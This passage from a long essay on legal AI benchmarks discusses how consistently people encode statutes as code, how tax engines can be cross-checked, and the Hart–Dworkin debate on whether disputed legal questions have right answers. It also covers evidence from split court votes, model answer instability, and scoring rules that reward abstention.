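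In a few places, the coders read the statute differently. Section 40(2) lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations and the third as ordinary statements, which loses the force of "shall". Only one of the printed rules mentions how substantial the copied part is, although the other two coders may have put this in a separate rule.

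Witt and colleagues also criticise the single atom for "research or study", because an Australian court had considered the two words separately. This problem seems less serious, because either purpose is enough for the exception. The program will return the right answer as long as the person entering the facts considers both.

The participants left the vaguest terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgement" of a work, for a person to decide, and marked them with an asterisk in the atom's description. This is more transparent than SARA's code, which doesn't mark where the encoder made a choice about residence. But two encodings can then match perfectly on a section while both leave its hardest question to whoever enters the facts.

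Witt and colleagues propose checking encodings against the law through a second review that follows the method of Australian courts. The coder reads the words in the context of the whole Act, considers its purpose, and tests the program on decided cases. They did only preliminary tests of this kind. Even a thorough review would produce what they call one subjective interpretation. Only a court can settle what a statute means, and Australian courts don't give advice before there is a dispute. The three encodings could therefore have been wrong even if they had been identical.

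### Two groups with the same training

In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Bhuiyan, Governatori and Saqi (2025) tried to make encodings more alike by teaching coders a method for writing them. Coders form each atom by joining a sentence's subject, predicate and object in a fixed order, so "copyright subsists in the work" becomes `Copyright_Subsist_Work`. Then they identify obligations and permissions, arrange the atoms into if-then form, and write the code.

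Eight law students in Dhaka learned the method in several training sessions and formed two groups of four. Both groups first encoded the three sections from Witt and colleagues' second week while the researchers monitored them. They then encoded the four exceptions and one further section independently. Bhuiyan and colleagues counted the atoms and rules that matched as written, then counted again after checking the files by hand for any that were worded differently but meant the same.

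| | Monitored | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that matched as written | 72 of 81 (89%) | 37 of 79 (47%) |
| Atoms that matched in meaning | 79 of 81 (98%) | 46 of 79 (58%) |
| Rules that matched as written | 65 of 75 (87%) | 13 of 72 (18%) |
| Rules that matched in meaning | 73 of 75 (97%) | 27 of 72 (38%) |

Agreement fell sharply when the students worked independently, even though they had more practice by then. The later sections may have been harder, but the lack of monitoring probably explains a good part of the drop. Bhuiyan and colleagues don't describe exactly what help the monitors gave. If the monitors steered both groups towards the same structure, the 97% mostly measures how well the students followed that guidance.

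In the last row, which is more informative for benchmarks, 45 of the 72 rules had no match even when differences in wording were ignored. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute the low agreement largely to mistakes. Some students overlooked critical points, confused conditions with consequences or lost concentration, and none were native English speakers. Nobody asked the groups to recheck the rules they differed on, so it is unknown how many differences would have remained.

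Bhuiyan and colleagues conclude from a comparison with Witt and colleagues' figures that their method drastically increases agreement. They knew of no other experiment in which several people encoded the same law, though the speeding study is much older. The comparison is weak because Witt's team tidied the text, while Bhuiyan's matched rules by meaning, which is more generous. Witt's participants also worked alone after their meeting, so the fairest comparison is between the two sets of independent work, where agreement was 17% and 38% of rules. The difference might come from the method, the more generous matching, or working in groups, where four people can talk one another out of an unusual choice. Bhuiyan and colleagues had no group that worked without the method.

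### Finding the conditions in German statutes

Before encoding a rule, a coder has to find which words state its conditions and which state its consequence. *ANNOTARES* measured how well people agree on this step alone. The lead author marked 539 sentences from the three German statutes, and at least one of five other annotators independently marked each sentence. For example, under the data protection law, an administrative offence "may be punished" by a fine of up to 50,000 euros. The offence is the condition and the fine is the consequence, even though the sentence contains no "if".

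Krippendorff's alpha between the lead author and individual annotators ranged from 0.826 to 0.942. The researchers removed seven sentences, about 1% of the total, which can't have changed these figures much. But someone encoding the statute couldn't leave those sentences out, because the program has to handle every sentence in the statute.

Agreement this high suggests that differences between encodings don't come from identifying the parts of a rule. But alpha is calculated over words, and the average sentence has 40 of them, so it can be high even when annotators disagree about a few important words. One sentence requires a body to provide documentation to the data protection commissioner "on request". If one annotator marks those two words as a condition and another marks them as part of the consequence, they still agree on the rest of the sentence. Yet a program built from the second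 annotator's conditions might require the documentation even if nobody had asked for it.

In 84.4% of cases, the annotations were identical or differed only trivially, such as by a misplaced punctuation mark. The lead author decided the rest, keeping their own label in 12.7% of cases and choosing the other annotator's in 2.9%, so their label prevailed in about four out of five real disputes. *ANNOTARES* justifies this by the expert's deeper understanding of the task, which is plausible, since the guidelines were meant to let people without legal expertise annotate. But this makes the final labels close to one person's reading, though the high alpha shows that other people who had learned the guidelines mostly shared it.

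### Programs that pass the same tests

Comparing the text of two encodings counts harmless differences in style as disagreements. It seems better to run both encodings on the same cases and compare their answers, which is also how a benchmark would check an encoding. But this tests the encodings only on the facts that appear in those cases.

Suppose a statute grants an allowance to anyone who "is over 65 or is blind unless living abroad". One encoder applies the exception to both groups, and another applies it only to blind people. In the Prolog below, `\+` means "it cannot be proved that".

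```
% The exception applies to both groups
wide(P) :- over_65(P), \+ abroad(P).
wide(P) :- blind(P), \+ abroad(P).

% The exception applies only to blind people
narrow(P) :- over_65(P).
narrow(P) :- blind(P), \+ abroad(P).
```

The benchmark has four cases.

| Person | Over 65 | Blind | Abroad | Wide exception | Narrow exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No | Allowance | Allowance |
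| Bob | No | Yes | No | Allowance | Allowance |
| Carol | No | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Dan | No | No | No | None | None |
| Erin (not in the benchmark) | Yes | No | Yes | None | Allowance |

Both programs score 100% on the four cases, and any lawyer would accept all four gold answers. The encoders' disagreement appears only with Erin, who is over 65 and lives abroad. The programs return the same answer for six of the eight possible combinations of the three facts. A benchmark could include thousands of people from those six combinations without revealing the difference.

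The difference does no harm if the benchmark uses only its four cases. But SARA's program was later used to label new pairings of sections and cases, and then the altered cases in SARA+. If someone used the wide program to label new cases, Erin's would get the gold answer "no allowance", and the program's perfect score on the first four cases would make that answer look well tested.

Software engineers have the same problem. Padye (2024) illustrates it in *AI-Driven Statutory Reasoning via Software Engineering Methods* with a function that returns the larger of two numbers, `a` and `b`. Two tests check that the function returns 2, one with the inputs 1 and 2 and the other with 2 and 1. If a programmer mistypes `return a` as `return 2`, both tests still pass, even though together they run every line of the function. A third test, with 3 and 1, exposes the mistake because the function returns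 2 instead of 3.

The remedy Padye describes is called mutation testing. The tester makes a small change to a program and then looks for a case on which the old and new versions differ. Removing `\+ abroad(P)` from the first line of the wide program turns it into the narrow one, so a search for a case on which the two differ will find Erin's.

Padye tried this on the US tax code with Claude 3 Opus, a language model from 2024. Section 63(f)(1)(B) gives a taxpayer a larger deduction if the taxpayer's spouse is 65 or older and the taxpayer can also claim an exemption for the spouse. Padye removed the second condition and asked Claude for a case in which only the altered rule would apply. Claude invented Ellie and Frank, a married couple who file separately. Frank is 66 and has his own income, so Ellie can't claim an exemption for him. She would get the larger deduction only under the altered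 rule. The case works, but Claude's explanation gives the extra deduction to Frank instead of Ellie, so a person still needs to check the reasoning.

A case like Erin's can show that two encodings differ, but a lawyer still has to read the statute to decide which one is right. If the sources don't settle how far the exception reaches, Erin's case may well be contested. Mutation testing also finds only the differences that a tester's changes happen to produce. If both encoders misunderstood what "abroad" means, no small change to the code would reveal it.

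### Comparing tax engines

A tax engine is a program that calculates the tax due on a return. Benchmark builders can use one to produce exact gold answers for as many returns as they like, much as SARA's program produced its tax amounts. The score then measures agreement with that engine, including its mistakes. Witt and colleagues recount that legal errors in Australia's automated robodebt system led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of wrong welfare debts and ended in a settlement of more than A$1.8 billion. Comparing those debts with the system's own output would not have revealed the errors.

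Comparing results with a second engine, built by a different team, would catch some errors. If one team has mistyped a tax rate, the engines will disagree on every return that uses it. Other bugs are harder to find, even with many returns. In one of Padye's examples, which uses hypothetical inflation figures, a base deduction of $12,000 rises by 24.81%, or $2,977.20 before rounding. An engine that rounds to the nearest $50 adds $3,000, while one that always rounds down adds $2,950. The tax code specifies the rounding, so at least one engine has a bug. But if the rise had been 24.6%, or $2,952, both engines would have added $2,950. All returns for the same tax year use the same inflation figure, so comparing even a million of that year's returns might not reveal the bug.

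Whether two encodings appear to agree also depends on which outputs the builders compare. Suppose a couple has an adjusted gross income of $20,000 and a standard deduction of $24,000. One engine reports a taxable income of −$4,000, while the other reports zero. Padye, who is not a lawyer, found no rule against the negative figure, and notes that the US tax agency uses the term "negative taxable income" in a publication about later recoveries of amounts deducted in earlier years. Both engines calculate that the couple owes nothing, so a line-by-line comparison would reveal the difference, but a benchmark that compares only the final tax would miss it.

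Comparing outputs cannot reveal a convention that both engines share. If both teams learned from the same official instructions to treat a payment as income, their engines will agree on it whether or not the statute supports that reading. Suppose each engine is wrong on 50 of 1,000 returns, and a shared convention causes 25 of those errors, on the same returns for both. The engines will disagree on at most 50 returns, 25 because of each engine's own errors. If lawyers correct all of those, the 25 shared errors will remain in the gold answers because the engines agree on those returns.

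The engines also have to start from the same facts, so comparing their results can't reveal a choice somebody made while recording the facts, as in the boarding-school case. To test that step, two people would have to translate each story independently.

Padye describes another kind of test that doesn't need a second engine. The tester states a property that should always hold and checks it on many random inputs. For a tax engine, the property might be that a larger deduction never increases the tax. If two engines share a bug that breaks this rule, the test could find it even though their outputs match. But an engine that encodes a doubtful reading of "abode" can still pass every such test.

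Programs written by the same language model are a weak substitute for independent engines, because comparing them can't expose a reading that the model adopts every time. The repeated attempts in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation.

A second human encoding of SARA's statutes would not take especially long. Bhuiyan and colleagues mention an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder can encode four or five pages of legal text a day, though they add that burnout is common. At that rate, SARA's 16 pages would take three or four days. Translating all 376 stories again would take longer, but the second encoder could reuse the existing encodings of their facts. Running both programs on the existing cases would show some of the differences between them, and new cases written to make the programs disagree would show more. Tax lawyers could then concentrate on the cases where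 the programs give different answers.

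## Does disagreement show that the law has no single answer?

Suppose that two encodings give different answers to a tax case, and the lawyers who review it still disagree after rechecking their work. It is tempting to conclude that the law has no answer to this case, so any gold answer would be arbitrary. That conclusion depends on an argument with several steps:

1. Competent experts with the same facts and sources gave different answers.
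2. None of them made a mistake that a second look would have caught.
3. If a legal question has a correct answer, experts in this position can prove it to one another.
4. Therefore, this question has no correct answer.
5. Therefore, no gold answer to it can be right.

Larger panels, repeat labelling and written reasons can provide evidence for the first two claims, but not for the claim about proof, which concerns what makes a statement of law true. The last step also assumes that a gold answer can be right only if the question had a correct answer before anyone ruled on it.

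Experts can certainly disagree about a question that has an answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Experienced lawyers got 59% right, compared with about half for lay readers and 88% for language models. Each question had a correct answer, because the parties had signed it. But the lawyers lacked a crucial fact, the missing term itself, whereas the argument above is about experts who have everything relevant in front of them. (The experiment was partly a reply to critics who had written that there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".)

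### Hart and the judge's choice

An example from Dworkin's *No Right Answer?* (1978) helps to compare the main views. A statute provides that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and Tim argues that it is invalid. Few of the legislators had thought about Sunday contracts when they voted, and they are now evenly divided on whether the statute covers them.

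On Hart's account, a contract to desecrate a church would be a clear case, while a Sunday contract is in the uncertain margin, where the judge has to choose and neither choice is correct beforehand. Hart is most explicit about this in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, when discussing laws that require a "fair rate". Some rates are plainly extortionate and others are too low to keep anyone in business. For rates between these extremes, Hart denies that there is "one uniquely correct answer to be found" and sees only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests.

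Hart could therefore accept that Tom's contract has no correct answer, but his reason would be that the contract falls in the margin, not that experts disagree about it. Experts could all agree about an open question because they took the same course, or disagree about a clear one because some of them are confused. For an item in the margin, the gold answer is somebody's choice, and a benchmark that marks the other answer wrong treats a permissible choice as a mistake.

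Dworkin objects that a vague word doesn't have to leave the law vague, because a statute's effect also depends on how courts interpret statutes. Courts might follow a rule that vague wording changes the existing law only in cases the wording undisputedly covers. Tom's contract would then be valid because it is doubtful whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious. Hart answers that rules of interpretation contain general words too. Dworkin accepts this but treats it as one more fact for a lawyer to consider. In his view, it doesn't show that the question has no answer once the lawyer has considered everything.

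SARA's program treats a failed query as "no" even where the statute leaves the question open, a default somewhat like Dworkin's imagined rule. This default doesn't show that the law had an answer, because it comes from the programming language and a court might not follow it.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, attacked the supposedly clear cases instead. He imagined people mounting a truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but whether the ban on vehicles applies to it is much less obvious. As Schauer explains in an article for the debate's fiftieth anniversary, Fuller meant that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose. If Fuller was right, a benchmark writer can't ensure that an item has a clear answer just by choosing facts that fit the ordinary meaning of the rule's words.

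### Dworkin and the answer nobody can prove

Dworkin calls the claim about proof the "demonstrability thesis". It holds that a proposition cannot be true if nobody can demonstrate it once all the "hard facts" are known. Hard facts are physical facts and facts about what people do and think. To demonstrate a proposition is to support it with arguments that nobody who understands the proposition could rationally reject.

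He replies that the thesis is true only if hard facts are the only things that can make a legal proposition true. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks of it, then there are also moral facts, and a legal proposition might be true partly because of one, even if lawyers never agree on the proposition. A reader who believes only in hard facts will reject this reply. A survey of lawyers could not settle that dispute, because both sides expect lawyers to disagree.

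Dworkin also describes a game to show that whether a question has an answer can depend on the rules for calling a statement true. Some scholars discuss David Copperfield, the hero of Dickens's novel, as though he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement true only if Dickens said it or something else he said committed him to it, and false only if he was committed to denying it. The question of whether David had type A blood then has no answer. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it explains what is already known about David better than its opposite does. Almost every interesting question then has an answer, even though the text of the novel is the same.

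If legal practice resembles the looser game, the right answer about Tom's contract is the one that fits better with the political theory that best justifies the settled law. Dworkin thinks that ties are extremely rare in a mature legal system. But lawyers disagree about the best political theory at least as much as they disagree about Sunday contracts. One theory might explain more past decisions while another is more just, and it is hard to see what would determine how much each advantage counts. Dworkin can say that one ranking of the theories is correct even if nobody can prove it, but he then has to explain what makes it correct.

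Other critics attack Dworkin's logic. He argues that lawyers treat "not valid" as the denial of "valid", which leaves no third category for Tom's contract. Oxford Law Blogs' *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (2024) describes this as an attempt to constrain his opponents by limiting what counts as the negation of a legal proposition. Farago (1980), in *Judicial Cybernetics*, concludes that the right-answer claim fails but the rest of Dworkin's theory is stronger without it.

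If Dworkin is right, a contested item has a correct answer, but a benchmark builder can't demonstrate whether it is the gold answer or one the benchmark marks wrong. A vote among experts wouldn't settle it. Hart would say that marginal cases have no single correct answer to find. On either view, the builder can't prove that a model deserves to lose the mark.

### Letting an authorised court decide

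On an institutional view, an authorised body's ruling settles a legal question regardless of who disagreed. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* contains much of the case for this view. A legislature may require companies to charge a fair rate and leave an agency to specify the rate for each industry. Reasonable people can defend different figures until the agency acts, and then the figure in the regulation is the answer. Courts similarly decide what counts as reasonable care when a rule demands it. People may find out only after an accident what the rule required of them, and if the court's decision is a precedent, it guides later cases much as a regulation would.

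The argument's last step therefore fails. The question of whether Tom's contract is valid might have no correct answer on Monday but have one on Tuesday, when the highest court rules that it is valid. From then on, "valid" is the right gold answer to the question of how courts treat such contracts. It stays right even if half the profession thinks the court made a mistake, though it may need updating if the court overrules its decision.

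The trouble with this view is that it seems to make the highest court infallible. Hart considered this problem in *The Concept of Law* by imagining a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he accepted that judges have some discretion but denied that this turns the law into such a game. Players in an ordinary match have to accept the scorer's decision but can still say he misapplied the rules. Similarly, a lawyer can accept that a ruling is final and still argue that the court should overrule it.

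Applying a ruling to a different case also requires interpreting it. The Tax Court treated spouses under one roof as members of the same household, but its decision doesn't plainly cover a couple who divide their house into two flats with separate front doors. Experts could still disagree about an item describing that couple, even though the court had settled the case about the basement.

### Dissents in the US Supreme Court

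Split courts provide good evidence for the first two claims in the argument. The judges are experts who have heard both sides argue the case and have read one another's drafts. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a dissent that takes weeks to write. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses split appeal decisions from the United States, England and Ireland as examples of hard questions, and concludes that such questions have no "uncontroversial ground truth". The word "uncontroversial" is important, because a controversial answer might still be correct.

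Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, present LePhilBench, a data set of 489 US Supreme Court cases decided between December 2005 and June 2025, each with exactly one opinion of the Court and one dissent. For each of the 110 test cases, the researchers wrote or adapted a yes/no question that the two opinions answer in opposite ways. Three annotators with legal training recorded each opinion's answer, and a law professor resolved the annotators' disagreements.

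LePhilBench stores "yes" as the gold answer for one opinion and "no" for the other, rather than using the majority's answer for both. A model has to predict how a particular justice answered, given the facts, the question and a profile of the justice's legal philosophy, but not the justice's name. Because the gold answers record what the justices wrote, they can all be correct even if the legal question has no correct answer.

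Zheng and colleagues also tested ten models without the profile, which makes the input the same for both opinions, so overall accuracy has to be 50%. On average, the models gave the Court's answer in 90.9% of cases. Always giving the more common answer, yes or no, would have matched the Court in only 57.3%. Zheng and colleagues think the models mostly recalled the outcome. Every case had a dissent, so a builder would have been wrong to take the models' agreement as a sign that the law was clear.

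| Average over ten models | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on opinions of the Court | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy on dissents | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The profile improved overall accuracy, so the disagreements are at least partly predictable from how justices think about law. It covers 14 tendencies, such as whether a justice gives priority to a statute's text or its purpose. One tendency is close to political ideology, but the average gain was still about ten points without it. Careless errors would not follow a justice's philosophy. However, the models still got most dissents wrong, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a profile might help a model recognise the justice.

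None of this favors Hart over Dworkin. Hart would expect judges with different values to make different choices where the rules leave the answer open. Dworkin would say that one of the philosophies is better and that judges who follow the others are predictably mistaken.

### Split votes in Strasbourg

Disagreement is much less common in the data from the European Court of Human Rights. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) collected the judges' votes in about 11,000 cases, which yielded 17,604 pairs of a case and an article allegedly violated. The judges split on only about 7% of these pairs. In roughly 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers, a single judge disagreed with the other six.

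The 7% could underestimate how often the seven judges would disagree if each answered alone. They discuss the case before voting, so a vote can be unanimous even if they started with different views, and a judge who still has mild doubts may decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble.

Xu and colleagues compared how evenly judges' votes were divided in different kinds of case to investigate why the judges split. They measured this with entropy, which is higher when votes are more evenly divided. Average entropy was 0.62 in cases brought by vulnerable applicants and 0.50 in others. It was slightly higher in cases against countries with strong democracies (0.51 versus 0.48). The court has never defined vulnerability, so judges may disagree about who counts as vulnerable, which is the sort of doubt Hart described.

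The court's key cases had slightly lower entropy than the rest, although they often raise new legal issues. The court chooses key cases after deciding them and may prefer to promote decisions on which the judges agreed, so the lower entropy doesn't show that new issues cause less disagreement.

Xu and colleagues then trained LegalBERT, a small language model specialised in legal text, to predict violations from the facts and the alleged articles. It did worse where the judges disagreed, scoring 53.7 on split pairs and 69.3 on unanimous ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. But within the split pairs, how evenly the judges divided was almost unrelated to how hard the case was for the model to predict (correlation −0.07, not statistically significant).

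They also tested the model's stated probabilities in two ways. Confidence calibration compares the probabilities with how often the model is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. Human calibration compares them with the judges' votes. If six of seven judges (86%) find a violation, a model that gives a violation a probability of 60% is 26 points off.

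Two adjustments were tried. Temperature scaling applies one rule to make all the model's probabilities less extreme. Training on soft labels replaces the outcome with the judges' vote shares, so a 6–1 vote becomes 0.86 instead of 1. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| | Confidence calibration error | Distance from votes, unanimous pairs | Distance from votes, split pairs |
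|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.8 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| After temperature scaling | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| Trained on soft labels | 22.3 | 24.7 | 40.7 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the first kind of error and seems to have helped with the split votes too, but it did so by pushing nearly every prediction towards 50%. A model that always answered 50% would be 7 points off a 4–3 vote and 36 points off a 6–1 vote, but 50 points off every unanimous one. The adjusted model's predictions were closer to the judges' votes when the judges disagreed and further away when they agreed, so the scaling had not made the model better at distinguishing split votes from unanimous ones.

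Soft labels barely helped, probably because so few votes were split that most labels stayed at 0 or 1. Larger models might do better, but Xu and colleagues did not test any. Even a model that matched the votes perfectly would only predict how judges vote, and a 6–1 decision doesn't mean the majority has an 86% chance of being right about the law.

### Outcomes that could have been different

The recorded outcome of a case also depends on what the parties did. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) take the concept of label indeterminacy from medicine. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) defines it as a situation in which some labels are unknowable and every way of estimating them relies on arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. For example, if doctors withhold life-sustaining treatment, nobody can find out whether the patient would have survived with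 it.

A settlement prevents a court from deciding a case, and if the losing side accepts a judgment, nobody learns whether a higher court would have reversed it. These missing rulings are a different problem from the one that divides Hart and Dworkin, because they can occur even when the law is clear. Suppose Alice is clearly entitled to a $2,000 tax refund but settles for $1,500 because a trial would cost more than the difference. Every tax lawyer may agree that she was owed $2,000, yet the record contains only a settlement for $1,500 and no judgment.

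Steging and Zbiegień studied 6,093 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Chambers decided 5,902 of them, and the Grand Chamber, the 17-judge body with the final say, decided the other 191. Steging and Zbiegień treated only the Grand Chamber's decisions as ground truth, because the Grand Chamber might have decided the Chamber cases differently. They then trained models using nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. One method kept the Chamber's outcomes and another dropped its cases. Others used the individual votes, for example by recording a violation if at least one judge had found one.

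In one case, which Steging and Zbiegień selected as an illustration, the average predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, depending on the method. The best method also depended on which court's decisions they wanted to predict. Training only on Grand Chamber decisions gave a Matthews correlation of 0.19 on Grand Chamber test cases and 0.00 on Chamber cases. Keeping the Chamber's outcomes gave −0.05 on Grand Chamber cases and 0.14 on Chamber cases. There were only 34 Grand Chamber test cases, and results varied widely between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is very uncertain.

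A Chamber judgment is a good gold answer when an item asks how the case ended, because the judgment binds the parties unless the Grand Chamber replaces it. If the item asks what the Grand Chamber would decide, the answer is unknown. A benchmark that confuses these questions could mark a lawyer's correct answer as wrong.

### Why litigation selects close cases

Leaving settled cases out of a data set avoids the missing labels but creates a selection problem, because parties don't settle at random. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in their 1984 article, *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. A trial costs both parties money, so they usually settle if they expect roughly the same result and go to trial if their predictions are far apart.

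A simple version uses the amount at stake, J, the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, p, and the defendant's estimate of the same chance, d. Each side would spend c on a trial. The plaintiff will accept any offer above pJ − c, and the defendant will pay up to dJ + c. No settlement can satisfy both if

pJ − c > dJ + c, or (p − d)J > 2c

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $15,000. The parties will go to trial only if the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

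In a clear case, the plaintiff might put the chance of a plaintiff win at 97% and the defendant might put it at 90%. The plaintiff would accept as little as $82,000 and the defendant would pay up to $105,000, so they settle. In a close case, the same slight misjudgement of the evidence can lead a party to predict victory instead of defeat. The plaintiff might put the chance of a plaintiff win at 70% and the defendant might put it at 35%. The plaintiff wants at least $55,000, but the defendant will pay no more than $50,000, so they go to trial.

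Experts' rate of disagreement can be much higher in court cases than in everyday applications of the law. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 applications of a rule, 100 are close. Experts disagree on half of the close ones and none of the others, so they disagree on 0.5% overall. If half of the close cases and 1% of the clear ones reach a court, the court hears 50 close cases and 99 clear ones. Experts disagree on about 25 of these 149 cases, or 17%. A researcher who had only the court's cases would overestimate everyday disagreement more than thirtyfold.

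More cases drop out after the trial. The losing side appeals only if it thinks an appeal is worthwhile, and the US Supreme Court takes some cases because lower courts have interpreted federal law differently. LePhilBench then keeps only cases with a dissent. Its 489 cases therefore can't show how often experts disagree when they apply a statute to ordinary facts, such as those of SARA's invented families.

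Priest and Klein's theory predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of the cases that reach trial, if both sides have equal stakes and are about equally well informed. Steging and Zbiegień's data partly fit this prediction. Chambers found a violation in 87% of the fair-trial cases before 2015, so most of those cases were probably not close. The Grand Chamber, which hears a small and highly selected group of cases, found a violation in 63%. That figure fell to 47% from 2015 onwards, though it covers only 34 cases.

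A trial is poor evidence that a particular legal question is open. Parties can disagree about the facts when the law is clear, and a state may defend a weak case for reasons a private company wouldn't have, such as avoiding an embarrassing admission. The lack of a trial doesn't show that a question is settled either. If most taxpayers follow the tax agency's reading of a section of the tax code because fighting it would cost too much, a real dispute about that section may never reach a judge.

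### When a model changes its answer

Language models sometimes answer the same legal question differently each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured this with 500 US appeal decisions in which one of the three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, changed the names and presented the best arguments for both sides with equal strength. Three models then answered each question 20 times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if it didn't choose the same party every time.

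| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The test for instability is also strict, because a model that chose the same party 95% of the time would have a 64% chance of changing its answer at least once in 20 attempts.

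Model instability was not a reliable sign of expert disagreement. Judges had disagreed about all 500 questions, but Claude 3.5 was perfectly stable on 447 of them. The models also tended to be unstable on different questions, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18 between them. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected by chance. Some questions may therefore tend to make models unstable, but most of the instability was specific to each model.

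The likely causes are technical, not legal. A company may send identical requests to different servers, or its computers may add the same numbers in a different order, so that rounding produces slightly different totals. These small differences can change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not confirm the causes because the companies do not disclose enough about their systems.

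A legal expert reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the competing interests. This result is less impressive because each summary already contained good arguments for both sides. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that the task involves every issue in a case, not one question of interpretation. A change of answer therefore doesn't show which phrase in a statute, if any, the model found unclear.

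The study also has no comparison group of unanimous decisions, so it cannot show whether the models were more stable on questions that judges found easy. Evidence from outside law suggests that they might have been. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a model compared the responses of two other models, 21.2% of its verdicts changed on an identical second run. The verdicts that never changed were those where one response was plainly better. Instability might therefore help a benchmark builder decide which items to send to lawyers, but only the lawyers' answers could show that they disagree.

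Models may do better if they can report doubt directly. In LePhilBench, annotators and models could answer "hard to say" when classifying the philosophy behind an opinion. Every model chose this option more often when the annotators split two to one than when all three agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. This is a closer connection with human disagreement than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could show, although the question was how a judge reasons, not what the law requires.

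Models can also agree with one another while experts are divided. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam answers. On some answers, the examiners disagreed about how the grading rules treat the omission of a decisive citation. One reading puts the answer in a lower band, while the other only changes its mark within the same band. Both readings were consistent, but 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the range of the two examiners who shared a reading. Only one model came close to the third examiner's marks, and not consistently. A benchmark builder who polled only the models would have found a strong consensus and missed the examiners' dispute.

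## What should a benchmark or a reward do with disputed items?

After a benchmark builder removes errors and supplies missing facts, competent lawyers may still disagree on some items. Using one lawyer's answer as the gold answer for those items lowers the highest score a model can be expected to get. Using it in training can teach the model to treat disputed questions as settled.

### What disputed items do to a score

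Take an invented benchmark of 1,000 items. Lawyers agree on 800 of them and split 70/30 on each of the other 200, and for every item the gold answer is the view of one lawyer picked at random. Even a model that knows exactly how lawyers split can do no better on a disputed item than give the more popular answer, which matches the gold answer 70% of the time. Its expected score is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94

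Another lawyer would score slightly lower, at about 92%, because she would sometimes hold the minority view, and two random lawyers agree on 58% of such items. A model at 94% would appear to be better at law than she is, when it may only be better at picking the popular answer.

The ceiling rises to 95.7% if three lawyers vote on each gold answer, and to 96.7% if five do. Larger panels pick the popular answer more reliably, but that answer can still be wrong.

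The ceiling on a model's score disappears if one lawyer labels everything and the model can learn her habits. Suppose she always counts a child's terms at boarding school as time at home. The model could infer this from a few labelled examples and then match her on every similar case.

For SARA, the effect is probably small. If lawyers split 70/30 on 5% of the 272 yes/no cases that Kordjamshidi and colleagues used, the accuracy ceiling would be 98.5%. Disputes would then account for about four of Gemini 3 Pro's 14 misses.

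### When abstaining pays

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which tests whether models abstain when the right legal authority is missing, notes that almost all comparable legal data sets include the correct answer among the options and count every error the same.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a different scoring rule. The instructions state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75%, the loss is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

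p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its own formula gives 3.)

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on how much harm it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. Tax may be easier than most fields, since Jurayj and colleagues could estimate the cost of errors in dollars. Existing training methods usually apply the same penalty for every user. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common scheme, which scores right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, sets the confidence threshold for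 answering at 50% on every question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a way to train a model to follow a confidence target in the prompt, so that the same model could abstain more often for some users than for others.

### What a fixed encoding teaches

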